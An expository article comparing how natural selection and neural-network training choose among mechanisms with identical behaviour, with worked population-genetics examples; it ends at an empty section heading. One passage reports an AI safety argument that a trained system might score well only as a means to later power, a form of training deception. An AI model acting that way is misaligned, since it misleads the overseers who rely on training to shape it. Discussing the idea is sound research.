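# How selection acts among internally different mechanisms that produce identical behaviour

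## The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Two systems can have the same behaviour, meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs, but different mechanisms, the internal processes that turn inputs into outputs. Biologists find such pairs among gene circuits and proteins, and machine-learning researchers find them among neural networks, which are programs whose workings depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Both fields also study a process that selects by behaviour. Natural selection acts on what an organism does, and training changes a neural network's parameters according to its outputs. The question is whether such a process can still favour one mechanism over another when both produce identical behaviour.

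Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers has two versions. The division version divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. The subtraction version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Both versions give 4 for 100 and 12, but the first takes two divisions and the second takes ten subtractions. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, note that the subtraction version is slower and closer to what Euclid wrote, and that a child who has not learned division can carry it out.

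Different gene circuits can also produce the same behaviour in living cells. *Synthetic circuits reveal how mechanisms of gene regulatory networks constrain evolution* (Schaerli, Jiménez and colleagues, 2018) describes two artificial three-gene circuits in the bacterium *E. coli*. Both respond to the sugar arabinose by making a stripe, meaning that a fluorescent protein is abundant at intermediate concentrations of the sugar and scarce at low and high ones. In the "opposing gradients" circuit, arabinose raises the level of one repressor of the protein and lowers the level of another, so repression is weak only at intermediate concentrations. In the "concurring gradients" circuit, arabinose raises the levels of both an activator and a repressor of the protein, and the stripe forms at concentrations where the activator is already working but the repressor is still weak.

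A breeder who keeps every colony with a proper stripe and discards the rest would keep both circuits. Their shares could still change for reasons other than chance, because bacteria copy their genes imperfectly and copying errors affect the two mechanisms differently. When Schaerli and colleagues put random mutations into the regulatory regions, 45.5% of 215 mutants of the concurring circuit still made a stripe, against 32.9% of 234 mutants of the opposing circuit. The breeder would therefore discard more descendants of the opposing circuit. This is an inference, because the experimenters examined mutants one by one and did not let the two circuits compete over generations.

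### Three kinds of equivalence

The phrase "does the same thing" covers three situations, and they have different consequences for selection.

Sometimes the mechanism is the same and only its labels or units have changed. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights (the main kind of parameter), adds up the products and an offset, applies a fixed function called the activation, and passes the result on through further weights. Swap two units in a layer along with all their weights, and the network computes exactly what it did before. Often one can also rescale a unit: multiply its incoming weight $w$ and offset $b$ by a positive number $\alpha$, divide its outgoing weight $a$ by $\alpha$, and for every input $x$

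$$\frac{a}{\alpha}\,\sigma(\alpha w x+\alpha b)=a\,\sigma(wx+b).$$

Swapping works with any activation $\sigma$. Rescaling works only if multiplying the activation's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), so it fails for S-shaped activations such as sigmoid and tanh.

Swapping units doesn't change how noise affects a network, but rescaling does. A network with swapped units has the same weights in a different order, and no process that treats all units alike can favour one order over another. To see the effect of rescaling, compare a balanced unit that passes its input through unchanged, with both weights equal to 1, and a rescaled twin with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. For an input of 1, an error of 0.1 in the outgoing weight makes the balanced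 unit give 1.1 and the rescaled unit 1.2. The same error in the incoming weight gives 1.1 and 1.05. The rescaled unit's output is therefore 0.1 less accurate in the first case and only 0.05 more accurate in the second.

Different algorithms can also agree on every possible input, as Euclid's two versions do, which makes them fully equivalent. In *System drift and speciation*, Schiffman and Ralph (2021) use a mathematical model to work out how much a gene network can vary without changing its output. Their smallest example has two genes, and its output is the level of gene 1, which oscillates. In one version, gene 2 activates gene 1, and gene 1 represses gene 2. In another, gene 2 represses gene 1, gene 1 activates gene 2, and each gene also regulates itself. The level of gene 2 changes differently over time in the two versions, but the level of gene 1 is the same at every moment for any input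 signal. Networks of three or more genes can also produce this output. The model is linear (each gene's level changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the gene levels and the input), so the result does not apply exactly to real cells.

Blass and his co-authors argue that no precise line separates relabelling an algorithm from replacing it with a different one. In one of their examples, a program answers a question by following a path through a tree of 63 yes/no values, reading only the six on its path. Another program reads all 63 first and then consults a table. These look like different algorithms, but a series of programs connects them. Each program in the series reads the first $k$ values in advance and follows the path from there, and it differs from its neighbour by what looks like a detail of bookkeeping. Blass and his colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same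 depends on one's purpose. For a study of selection, a difference matters if it can change the resources a system needs to run, how the system responds to mutation or noise, or how selection arrives at it. By that standard, even a rescaled unit can count as different.

In the remaining, weaker case, two systems are equivalent in training only. They agree on the inputs that occur in training but disagree on others. Suppose that a network has two inputs and that the second is zero in every training example. The weight on the second input can then take any value without affecting the training outputs, but it affects the output whenever that input is not zero. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives the general form of this result for two-layer linear networks (networks without an activation function), where the training data do not constrain the weights on any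 input direction absent from the training inputs.

This weaker equivalence worries some writers on AI safety. The essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* considers AI systems that obtain the highest possible score in training for different reasons. One might pursue the score itself, for instance, while another pursues it as a means to long-term power. Training gives no basis for telling them apart, but the essay argues that they could behave radically differently in later use. The argument rests on a simple causal model, not an experiment. An earlier essay by the same author, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treats "motivation" in this sense as a device for predicting a system's choices, which need not correspond to any identifiable part of the network.

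Mechanisms that behave identically in training can differ on a wider range of inputs, unless they are fully equivalent and so behave identically on every input. In biology it may be hard to tell which is the case. Schiffman and Ralph point out that parts of a gene network that no current input affects could begin to matter if a previously constant feature of the environment changed.

### From parameters to mechanism to behaviour

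A network's parameters, or an organism's genotype (its genetic makeup), determine a mechanism, which in turn determines behaviour. Biologists usually call the visible output the phenotype. Schiffman and Ralph call the internal molecular levels the "kryptotype" because they are hidden from direct selection.

Both maps are many-to-one. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same mechanism. Payne and Wagner (2013), in *Constraint and Contingency in Multifunctional Gene Regulatory Circuits*, examined every circuit in a space of millions of model gene circuits and found that many genotypes can produce the same function. The number of such genotypes falls exponentially as the same circuit has to perform more functions, though it can remain very large when the functions are few.

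*Mechanistic Explanations for Restricted Evolutionary Paths That Emerge from Gene Regulatory Networks* distinguishes six mechanisms that make a stripe. Some wiring diagrams can work by more than one of these mechanisms, depending on their exact parameter values, so the wiring alone does not determine the mechanism. *Quantitative system drift compensates for altered maternal inputs* (Wotton, Jiménez-Guri and colleagues, 2015) gives a natural example from flies. It compares the genes that lay out the body segments in the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. These genes produce equivalent final patterns in the two species even though they receive different signals from the mother and switch on with markedly different timing.

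A neural network's internal activity can vary almost without limit while its behaviour stays the same. Braun and colleagues studied a two-layer linear network whose task is to place items in a hierarchy. They chose weights that make its internal activity, plotted item by item, form the outline of an elephant, and the network's outputs on the task are still perfect.

Researchers looking for the mechanism in a trained network usually look for a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a graph of components that causally interact to produce a given behaviour. In experiments on small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and several algorithms that each matched its internal computation perfectly by the standard test. Claims that training selected "the" mechanism therefore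 depend partly on how the researchers drew the mechanism's boundary.

### Selection and training in brief

In biology, the fitness of a type is the average number of surviving offspring its members leave. Differences in fitness change the shares of existing types, while mutation, an error in copying the genotype, turns one type into another. The replicator-mutator equation describes both effects. A neutral set is a group of genotypes that have equal fitness and are connected by single mutations. A population can move through such a set without any visible change.

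The counterpart of fitness in machine learning is the loss, which measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones, so lower is better. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats, often millions of times. The parameter settings that reach the lowest loss form the equal-loss set.

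Computing the gradient on all the data at each step would take a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes it on a small random sample and draws a new sample for the next step. The random difference between the sample's gradient and the gradient on all the data is called gradient noise. If a network fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero, so there is no gradient noise. Random errors in the target outputs, called label noise, keep the gradient noise from disappearing.

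Many training procedures also include weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. It shrinks every parameter a little at each step unless the gradient from the training data offsets the shrinkage.

Training can favour some equal-loss solutions over others even in a network with only two parameters. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two numbers, $w_1$ and $w_2$, to reproduce an input by multiplying it by each in turn. Any pair with $w_1w_2=1$ does this perfectly, so $(1,1)$, $(2,0.5)$ and $(-1,-1)$ all belong to the equal-loss set. With label noise, SGD quickly reached the curve of perfect solutions, then drifted slowly along it to $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. The researchers explain this drift by the entropic term, an extra term in the effective loss that approximates the effect of finite, noisy steps.

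### What can break a tie

Five things could make one of several equally good mechanisms more common: a smaller direct penalty, greater robustness, a larger share of parameter space, being easier to reach first, and chance.

Selection among mechanisms with identical behaviour is easiest to explain when it directly penalises some of them. One gene circuit may use more energy than another, and one program may take longer to run. Weight decay deliberately penalises large weights in a neural network, which can greatly narrow the choice of mechanism. Braun and colleagues show that if the sum of squared weights must be as small as possible, the training data fix how similar the internal activity is for any two inputs, and only rotations and reflections of the whole pattern remain free. Strictly speaking, this explanation resolves the puzzle by dropping its premise that selection depends on outputs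 alone.

Robustness is the degree to which behaviour survives small changes to the genotype or the parameters. The two stripe circuits differ in robustness, and the lopsided unit lacks it. In neural networks it is usually called flatness, meaning how slowly the loss rises around a solution. In the linear networks studied by Braun et al., robustness to noise in the parameters forces the internal representation to reflect the task, but robustness to noise in the inputs does not.

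A mechanism may also win because more parameter settings produce it than produce its rivals. Mutation or a random starting point will then supply it more often, which is known as supply bias. The counting argument in AI safety applies this idea, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists it among its considerations. The argument is that a great many long-term goals would lead a system to perform well in training for the sake of later influence, so such systems might be likelier than systems that pursue only the score. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that such counts prove nothing until it is known how likely a neural network is to have each goal. The objection is sound, because counting goals does not measure how much of parameter space produces each one.

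A mechanism can occupy a large share of parameter space without being the one that training finds. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) observes that a region of solutions with a vanishingly small volume can still attract a large fraction of training runs if it is flat enough or if the surrounding gradients lead towards it. The result also depends on the order of events in training. A system penalized a few times early on for a crude form of cheating may never try the subtler form that would have raised its score, in which case it keeps the mechanism it happened to acquire first.

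When nothing favours one mechanism over another, chance can decide which one appears. In a finite population, the shares of equivalent types fluctuate at random, which biologists call neutral drift. In a neural network, chance enters through the random starting parameters. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same loss developed different internal structures depending on their starting values. Repeated runs show whether chance alone explains the results. If a mechanism appears in nine runs out of ten where an even split was expected, chance may still decide which mechanism a single run produces, but something else must be making that mechanism more common.

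These causes often coincide. A mechanism on a broad, flat stretch of parameter space is robust and also fills much of that space, so experimenters can't tell from its success alone which property was responsible. They can separate the causes only by changing one thing at a time. Switching off weight decay removes a direct penalty. Raising the mutation rate or the gradient noise strengthens selection for robustness without changing the volume of each solution. To measure volume alone, experimenters can draw parameters at random, with no training, and count how often each mechanism appears among the settings that happen to fit.

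## What population models predict for mechanisms of equal fitness

If two mechanisms behave identically and nothing else distinguishes their carriers, those carriers leave the same number of offspring on average. Population models follow the share of each type from one generation to the next, so they can show whether copying errors alone are enough to make one mechanism more common. The usual starting point is the replicator-mutator equation, which Duong and Han (2019), in *On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games*, write for $n$ types as

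$$\dot{x}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j f_j q_{ji}-x_i\bar f .$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type $i$, $\dot x_i$ is the rate at which that share changes, and $f_j$ is the fitness of type $j$. The number $q_{ji}$ is the probability that an offspring of type $j$ is of type $i$, and $\bar f=\sum_j x_jf_j$ is the average fitness. The sum in the equation counts all the new members of type $i$, whatever their parents' type. The subtracted term keeps the shares adding up to 1.

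Without copying errors, every offspring has its parent's type, and the equation reduces to the replicator equation, $\dot x_i=x_i(f_i-\bar f)$. The version for separate generations has the same form as Bayes' rule. If all types have the same fitness $f$, then $\bar f=f$ and every $\dot x_i$ is zero, so a population with 30% of one mechanism and 70% of another keeps those shares forever.

Errors that turn one intact type into another can change how common each type is. Suppose types A and B reproduce equally well and never fail, but 0.3% of A's offspring turn into B and 0.1% of B's turn into A. The shares stop changing when the two flows are equal, which happens when B makes up 75% of the population. B's majority comes entirely from the difference between the two error rates.

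### When errors break one mechanism more often

Most copying errors that matter do some damage. Suppose again that A and B reproduce equally, but that errors break 10% of A's offspring and only 2% of B's, and that broken individuals leave no offspring of their own. A further 0.1% of each type's offspring turn into the other type. So 89.9% of A's offspring are intact As, and 97.9% of B's are intact Bs. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of each type in one generation, the numbers in the next are, apart from a common growth factor,

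$$a'=0.899\,a+0.001\,b,\qquad b'=0.001\,a+0.979\,b .$$

The shares settle when $a$ and $b$ change by the same factor $\lambda$ in each generation. Solving the two equations gives $\lambda\approx0.97901$, and the first equation then gives $a/b=0.001/(\lambda-0.899)\approx0.0125$. B ends with about 98.8% of the living population, whatever the initial shares. A remains at about 1.2% only because B's errors keep producing it.

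B also spreads fairly quickly. If we ignore conversion, the ratio of Bs to As grows by a factor of $0.98/0.90\approx1.089$ per generation. To rise from 1% to 90% of the population, B has to go from a ratio of 1:99 to 9:1. This 891-fold increase takes $\ln 891/\ln 1.089\approx80$ generations.

An intact A and an intact B behave identically and have equally many offspring, and selection removes only individuals whose behaviour is wrong. One could still call B fitter, because more of its offspring are intact. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) defines a type's replacement rate as its fitness multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that escape mutation. B has the higher replacement rate, so the mechanisms differ in how many descendants they leave. After ten generations, again ignoring conversion, a typical B has 2.3 times as many living descendants as a typical A.

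Lower error rates slow this process but don't change its outcome. If all the error rates in the example are a hundred times lower, B still ends with 98.8% of a very large population, but it takes about 8,500 generations to rise from 1% to 90%.

### Populations spread over many genotypes

Many genotypes usually produce the same behaviour, but they differ in how many of their neighbours (the genotypes one letter away) also produce it. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out how a large population is distributed over such a neutral set. In their model, all genotypes in the set have the same fitness, and the genotypes around it have much lower fitness. Each offspring mutates with probability $\mu$, and a mutation is equally likely to lead to any of the parent's $K$ neighbours.

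Genotypes of two binary digits are enough to show the effect. Let 01, 11 and 10 work equally well, and let 00 be broken. The three working genotypes form a row, because single mutations connect 01 to 11 and 11 to 10. Every mutant of 11 works, but half the mutants of 01 and of 10 are broken. The adjacency matrix records which working genotypes are neighbours, with a 1 for each connected pair and a 0 elsewhere:

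$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now let $x_s$ be the share of genotype $s$ among the working members of the population. Its carriers in the next generation come from two sources: unmutated offspring of $s$, and mutated offspring of its neighbours. The model neglects the few mutants that return from broken genotypes. Once the shares have settled, every genotype's numbers change by the same factor $\lambda$ per generation (again leaving out the growth that all working genotypes have in common), so

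$$(1-\mu)\,x_s+\frac{\mu}{K}\sum_{t}G_{st}x_t=\lambda x_s .$$

Rearranging gives

$$\sum_t G_{st}x_t=\rho\,x_s,\qquad \rho=\frac{K(\lambda-1+\mu)}{\mu}.$$

The matrix therefore multiplies the list of shares by a constant, which makes the list an eigenvector of the matrix and the constant its eigenvalue. For a connected neutral set, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one eigenvector, up to scale, has all its entries positive. This is the principal eigenvector, which belongs to the largest eigenvalue. Since shares cannot be negative, the population must settle on it.

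The eigenvalue $\rho$ is also the average number of neutral neighbours per member of the population. This is because summing the left-hand side over all genotypes counts each share once for every neutral neighbour its genotype has.

For the three genotypes in a row, let each end have share $u$ and the middle have share $v$. The equations become $v=\rho u$ and $2u=\rho v$, so $\rho^2=2$. The shares are 29% for 01, 41% for 11 and 29% for 10, and the average member has $\rho=1.414$ neutral neighbours. An even spread would give an average of $(1+2+1)/3=1.333$. As a result, 29% of mutants are broken, compared with 33% for an even spread.

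Real neutral sets can show larger differences. Van Nimwegen and colleagues examined 51,028 RNA sequences that fold into the same shape. A population spread evenly across these sequences would have an average of 12.0 neutral neighbours per sequence, compared with a principal eigenvalue of 15.7.

The mutation rate $\mu$ does not appear in $G$, so it does not affect the final shares. Only mutant offspring change the distribution, and doubling the mutation rate doubles both the losses at fragile genotypes and the flow between neighbours, so the balance between the two stays the same. A higher mutation rate does bring the population to its final shares sooner. If the population begins with more 01s than 10s, that imbalance halves in about 97 generations when 1% of offspring mutate, and in about 9 when 10% do.

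Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, attributes this independence to the model's simplifying assumption that there are only two fitness values, working and broken. He finds that robustness depends on the mutation rate when mutants can also be partly functional. He measures robustness from 0, where mutation reduces the population's fitness as much as possible, to 1, where mutation does not reduce it at all. With at most one mutation per offspring, robustness rises with the mutation rate if working genotypes differ in fitness, and stays constant if they do not.

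### Why neighbours of neighbours matter

Populations gather on genotypes with many neutral neighbours, but a genotype's position in the set also affects its share. In a row of five working genotypes, the middle three have two neutral neighbours each, yet their shares at equilibrium are 23%, 27% and 23%. The central genotype has the largest share because its descendants must go through more mutations before one reaches the edge.

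In a more dramatic example from Altenberg, a gene can occur in 1 to 64 copies, each mutation adds or removes one copy, and one of the 64 copy numbers is lethal. Of the 63 viable genotypes, 62 have only neutral neighbours, so they would appear equally robust in a test of single mutations. Yet their shares of the population at equilibrium increase 20-fold with distance from the lethal genotype. Counting the single mutations a mechanism survives can therefore miss most of what determines how common it becomes in a large population.

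According to Altenberg, neither the original papers nor later studies had proved that the settled population is always more robust than an evenly spread one. His proof uses a property of symmetric matrices: the principal eigenvalue is the largest value that

$$\frac{\sum_{s,t}x_sG_{st}x_t}{\sum_s x_s^2}$$

can take for any list of numbers $x$ that are not all zero. If all the entries are equal, this ratio is the average number of neutral neighbours over the set. The principal eigenvalue must be at least as large, and it is strictly larger unless every genotype has the same number.

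The exception is a neutral set in which all genotypes have equally many neutral neighbours. The principal eigenvector is then uniform, so a large population spreads evenly across the set. The review *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* describes random neutral sets that come close to this, and in which no significant robustness develops. It finds that significant robustness does develop when neutral links are so sparse that their average number per genotype stays fixed as sequences get longer. The effect depends on how unevenly neutral neighbours are distributed among genotypes, so a high average alone does not produce it.

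Robustness also cannot evolve if a mutant's type is independent of its parent's type, since all working genotypes then have the same chance of producing a working mutant. Geneticists call this kind of mutation "house-of-cards" because it destroys whatever the parent's lineage had built up.

Altenberg's theorem also requires mutation to be symmetric, meaning that a mutation from one genotype to another is as likely as the reverse. Without this condition, the fragile type can come to dominate. In the example of A and B, errors still break 10% of A's offspring and 2% of B's, but now 20% of B's offspring turn into A, while only 0.1% of A's turn into B. B is still more robust, in that more of its offspring work, but so many of them become As that only 78% are intact Bs, whereas 89.9% of A's offspring are intact As. As a result, A ends with 99.2% of the population.

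### The first generations

The eigenvector describes where a population ends up, which may be very different from where it begins. Van Nimwegen and colleagues point out that a population entering a neutral set from outside is more likely to arrive at a fragile genotype, because fragile genotypes have more neighbours outside the set. In the two-digit example, a single mutation from 00 can lead only to 01 or 10, so the population always enters at an end of the set. Each member begins with one neutral neighbour, and the average rises to 1.414 as the middle genotype spreads.

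During this early period, the shape of the neutral set can matter more than its final robustness. Blundell, Gallagher and Fink (2012), in *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate* ("neutral network" is the biologists' name for a neutral set), derive the size of a population after $t$ generations as

$$N(t)=N(0)\,q\,h^t .$$

Here $h$ is the long-term growth rate, which increases with robustness, and $q$, called regularity, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the population survives as it spreads out from its starting genotype, averaged over all possible starting genotypes. The paper compares this to trees spreading over an island. On a long, thin island, many seeds fall into the sea before the trees have covered the land. In one of the paper's examples, a population that starts at a badly placed genotype ends up about a ten-thousandth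 as large as one that starts at the best genotype.

If one set has the higher growth rate ($h_1>h_2$) and a second has the higher regularity ($q_2>q_1$), the first overtakes the second in average population after $\ln(q_2/q_1)/\ln(h_1/h_2)$ generations. Until then, the second set is larger on average, even though it is less robust. If the environment changes before that time, the first set's long-term advantage never appears.

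### Small populations and Kimura's neutral theory

All these calculations assume that the population is large enough for chance to average out. In a small population, some individuals have more offspring than others by chance. Without mutation, this neutral drift eventually leaves a single type.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura's neutral theory of molecular evolution predicts that most of the genetic changes that accumulate in a lineage have no effect on fitness and spread by drift. It also predicts that these neutral changes take over at a rate that doesn't depend on population size. If each member of a population of size $M$ produces a neutral mutant with probability $u$ per generation, then $Mu$ such mutants arise per generation. Each has a $1/M$ chance of eventually replacing all other types, because all $M$ individuals are equally fit. Neutral changes therefore take over at a rate of $Mu\times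 1/M=u$ per generation.

Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) observe in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* that neutral theory usually assumes constant robustness. In a neutral set, however, $u$ varies between genotypes. A genotype $s$ with $d_s$ neutral neighbours has $u=\mu d_s/K$, so a population leaves 11 twice as fast as it leaves 01 or 10.

When $M\mu$ is far below 1, mutants are so rare that each one either disappears or takes over before the next arises. The whole population then shares one genotype at a time and moves through the neutral set as a single lineage. Van Nimwegen and colleagues compare the population to a blind ant that picks a neighbouring genotype at random and steps there only if that genotype works. The ant reaches 11 twice as often as it reaches 01, but it stays at 01 twice as long because half its attempts to leave fail.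 In the long run it spends a third of its time on each of the three genotypes. The average number of neutral neighbours is 1.333, the same as for an even spread, so robustness brings no advantage.

A type that survives every mutation gains at most the mutation rate, $\mu$, per offspring over a type that survives none. In a population of size $M$, chance overwhelms an advantage much smaller than $1/M$, so when $M\mu$ is far below 1, no difference in robustness is large enough for selection to favour the more robust type.

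If all error rates for A and B are 10,000 times lower than before, errors break 0.001% of A's offspring and 0.0002% of B's, giving B an advantage of 0.0008% per generation. In a population of 1,000, which type is present at any time depends on chance, and each is present half the time over the long run because conversion is equally likely in both directions. In a population of ten million, B takes over, but its rise from 1% to 90% takes about 850,000 generations.

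Between the two limits, robustness rises with the product $M\mu$. In the RNA simulations by van Nimwegen and colleagues, robustness reached the large-population value at a product of about 500. Bloom and colleagues caution that the product is hard to estimate for natural proteins. Using the mutation rate of the whole protein, they put it at about 10 to 100 for proteins of typical length in bacteria, probably much higher in many viruses, and probably too low in humans and other multicellular organisms for their proteins to become more robust in this way.

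### How small populations can favour fragile genotypes

LaBar and Adami reported in 2017 that small populations can favour fragile genotypes, whereas the models so far would suggest that they favour neither fragile nor robust ones. A calculation with mutants of intermediate fitness shows one way small populations could favour fragility.

In the Moran model, a standard description of finite populations, one individual reproduces and one dies at each step. A single mutant whose fitness is $f$ times that of the other $M-1$ individuals takes over with probability

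$$\frac{1-1/f}{1-1/f^{M}} .$$

If a mutation lowers fitness by 1%, then $f=0.99$. In a population of 1,000, the mutant takes over with a probability of about 4 in 10 million, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a neutral mutant, so selection removes nearly all such mutations. In a population of 20, the probability is 4.5%, compared with 5% for a neutral mutant, so selection hardly affects the outcome.

Two mechanisms can initially work equally well but respond differently to errors. Suppose an error costs the first 1% of its performance and makes the second fail completely. The first is more robust, in the sense that an error does less damage. But in a population of 20, slightly damaged versions of the first mechanism repeatedly take over, and its performance declines. Failed versions of the second leave no offspring, so the intact version persists. A small population can therefore end up with the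 less robust mechanism. This is consistent with the eigenvector result, which assumes that no mutants are slightly damaged.

### Supply bias

A mechanism can also become common because mutation produces it often. Researchers have mostly studied this effect by comparing different behaviours or structures, but the same reasoning applies to different mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

The clearest data come from RNA, which folds into shapes that computers can predict from its sequence. Cowperthwaite, Economo and colleagues (2008), in *The Ascent of the Abundant*, predicted the shape of every possible RNA sequence of 12 to 18 letters. The 12-letter sequences form only 59 different shapes, and the 18-letter ones form 3,211. A few shapes have very many sequences each, while most have few. Random mutations are more likely to lead to an abundant shape than to a rare one, so a population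 can settle on an abundant shape even when a rare one would be fitter. The disparities grow quickly with length. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that, for RNA of 20 letters, the most frequent shape has 10 orders of magnitude more sequences than the least frequent. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* finds unequal frequencies in models of protein folding and the assembly of protein complexes, as well as RNA folding.

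Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, calculate that the time a population takes to discover a new phenotype is roughly inversely proportional to the phenotype's frequency among genotypes, in both large and small populations. In their RNA simulations, a frequent phenotype often took over even though mutation could also have produced a much fitter one, because the fitter one did not appear in time.

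Supply affects how common each mechanism is in the long run, as well as which arrives first, even when mechanisms don't differ in robustness. In the small-population limit, a population spends equal time on every genotype in a neutral set, so it spends nine times as long on a mechanism with nine genotypes as on a mechanism with one. If all genotypes are equally robust, a large population also spreads evenly across them, so each mechanism's share of the population again equals its share of the genotypes.

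When the more robust mechanism has fewer genotypes, population size can reverse the outcome. Suppose nine genotypes produce mechanism A and one produces mechanism B, and errors break 10% of A's offspring and 2% of B's, as before. Suppose also that each A genotype turns into B with probability 0.1%, and vice versa. A very large population ends with 89% B. If all the error rates are reduced in proportion until $M\mu$ is far below 1, a small population has mechanism A 90% of the time.

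Abundant phenotypes also tend to be robust. Cowperthwaite and colleagues note that a mutation is usually less likely to produce a new phenotype when it starts from a larger neutral set. *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model* treats the outcome as a balance between selection, which pushes populations towards fitter phenotypes, and drift, which pushes them towards phenotypes that more sequences produce. Comparing populations of different sizes is one way to distinguish the effect of robustness from that of supply, because only the advantage of robustness disappears in small populations.

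### The drift of gene circuits

Gene circuits can change their mechanism continuously while their behaviour stays exactly the same. The two versions of Schiffman and Ralph's two-gene oscillator belong to a whole family of circuits with identical output. If the external signal acts equally on both genes and the output is the level of gene 1, all two-gene circuits with this behaviour have the regulatory strengths

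$$A(\tau)=\frac{1}{\tau+1}\begin{pmatrix}\tau&1\\-2\tau(\tau+1)-1&-\tau\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tau\neq-1 .$$

The first row gives the effects of genes 1 and 2 on gene 1, and the second row gives their effects on gene 2. The version without self-regulation has $\tau=0$, and the version with it has $\tau=-2$. Mutations that change $\tau$ slightly, by adjusting all the strengths together, do not change the output, so selection on the output cannot oppose them.

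Schiffman and Ralph estimate that such changes move a population's average circuit by a small random step each generation. The expected square of that step is about the genetic variation within the population divided by its effective size $N_e$, which is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of random fluctuation. After $N_e$ generations, the average circuit has typically moved about as far as the population's members differ from one another at any one time. By then, two separated populations may have circuits that work equally well but no longer work when combined.

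Schiffman and Ralph note that, as a population drifts, selection for robustness will push it towards flatter parts of the set, where small changes to the circuit do less damage. In the simulations of *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development*, regulatory mechanisms kept changing over another 50,000 generations after the populations' fitness had levelled off.

Drift cannot reach some equivalent mechanisms, however. The strengths in $A(\tau)$ grow without limit as $\tau$ approaches $-1$. Since $\tau=0$ and $\tau=-2$ lie on opposite sides of that value, no sequence of small changes within this family leads from one circuit to the other. Similarly, in RNA, van Nimwegen and colleagues found that the sequences able to form the base pairs of their target shape fall into 64 groups that single mutations cannot connect, and the one group they analysed contained two separate neutral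 sets. The eigenvector result applies to each set separately. If drift cannot carry a population from one set to another, the population's starting point determines which mechanisms it can reach, however robust the others are.

Sexual reproduction complicates these predictions, because the models of A and B and of neutral sets assume that each offspring has one parent. Schiffman and Ralph point out that two parents with equivalent but differently wired circuits may have offspring that behave very differently from either. If many mixed offspring fail, carriers of a rare mechanism lose the largest share of their offspring, since most of their partners carry the common one. The common mechanism should then win even if it is somewhat less robust.

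### Survival of the flattest

A robust type can also outcompete a fitter one, which biologists call "survival of the flattest". *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) describes this as a slower, more robust population displacing a fast-reproducing but fragile one at high mutation rates. Because the robust type has to overcome a difference in fitness, this happens only above a critical mutation rate, whereas a more robust type can displace an equally fit one at any mutation rate if the population is large enough.

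Suppose A reproduces 5% faster than B. With the original error rates, A leaves $1.05\times0.90=0.945$ intact offspring for every 0.98 that B leaves, so B wins despite its lower fitness. If both error rates are halved, A leaves $1.05\times0.95=0.9975$ for every 0.99 that B leaves, so A wins. The two do equally well when both error rates are a little under 60% of their original values.

Blundell and colleagues give a general formula for this point. Let $U$ be the average number of mutations per offspring, and let $r$ be the fraction of mutations that are neutral, averaged over the settled population. A population on a neutral set with fitness $f$ grows by a factor of

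$$h=f\,[1-U(1-r)]$$

per generation. A more robust set (fitness $f_2$, robustness $r_2$) overtakes a fitter one ($f_1$, $r_1$) when $U$ exceeds approximately

$$\frac{f_1/f_2-1}{r_2-r_1} .$$

With equal fitness, the critical value is zero, which recovers selection among equals as the limiting case.

The fitness difference can be very large. In the model of Tejero and colleagues, a single best sequence of 20 letters replicates five times as fast as all other sequences. Nearly every change to the best sequence produces one of the others, whereas mutants of the others almost always stay in that group, so the group loses almost nothing to mutation. The best sequence disappears once fewer than a fifth of its copies are free of errors, which happens above an error rate of about 7.7% per letter. Tejero and colleagues argue that selection still acts at this point and favours the slower sequences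 because they are more robust. Biologists have long called the loss of the best sequence an "error catastrophe", and some have described it instead as the point at which mutation overwhelms selection.

Bull and colleagues add that the fitter type's share falls gradually towards zero as the mutation rate approaches the threshold. If mutations can also restore the fitter type, it never disappears from an infinitely large population, and there is no sharp threshold.

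Aston, Channon and colleagues (2013), in *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*, simulated populations that could occupy either a high, narrow fitness peak or a lower, broader one. Small populations lost the high peak at much lower mutation rates than large ones did, and the effect was strongest in populations of 100 or fewer. Earlier studies, which had not looked at such small populations, had concluded that population size made little difference. Part of the new result may come from how the critical mutation rate was defined, as the rate at which 95% of runs had lost the high peak within 10,000 generations. Small populations can lose a peak by chance, and this measure does not separate such losses from those caused by a competitive advantage of the broader peak.

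## Experiments with evolving molecules, viruses and digital organisms

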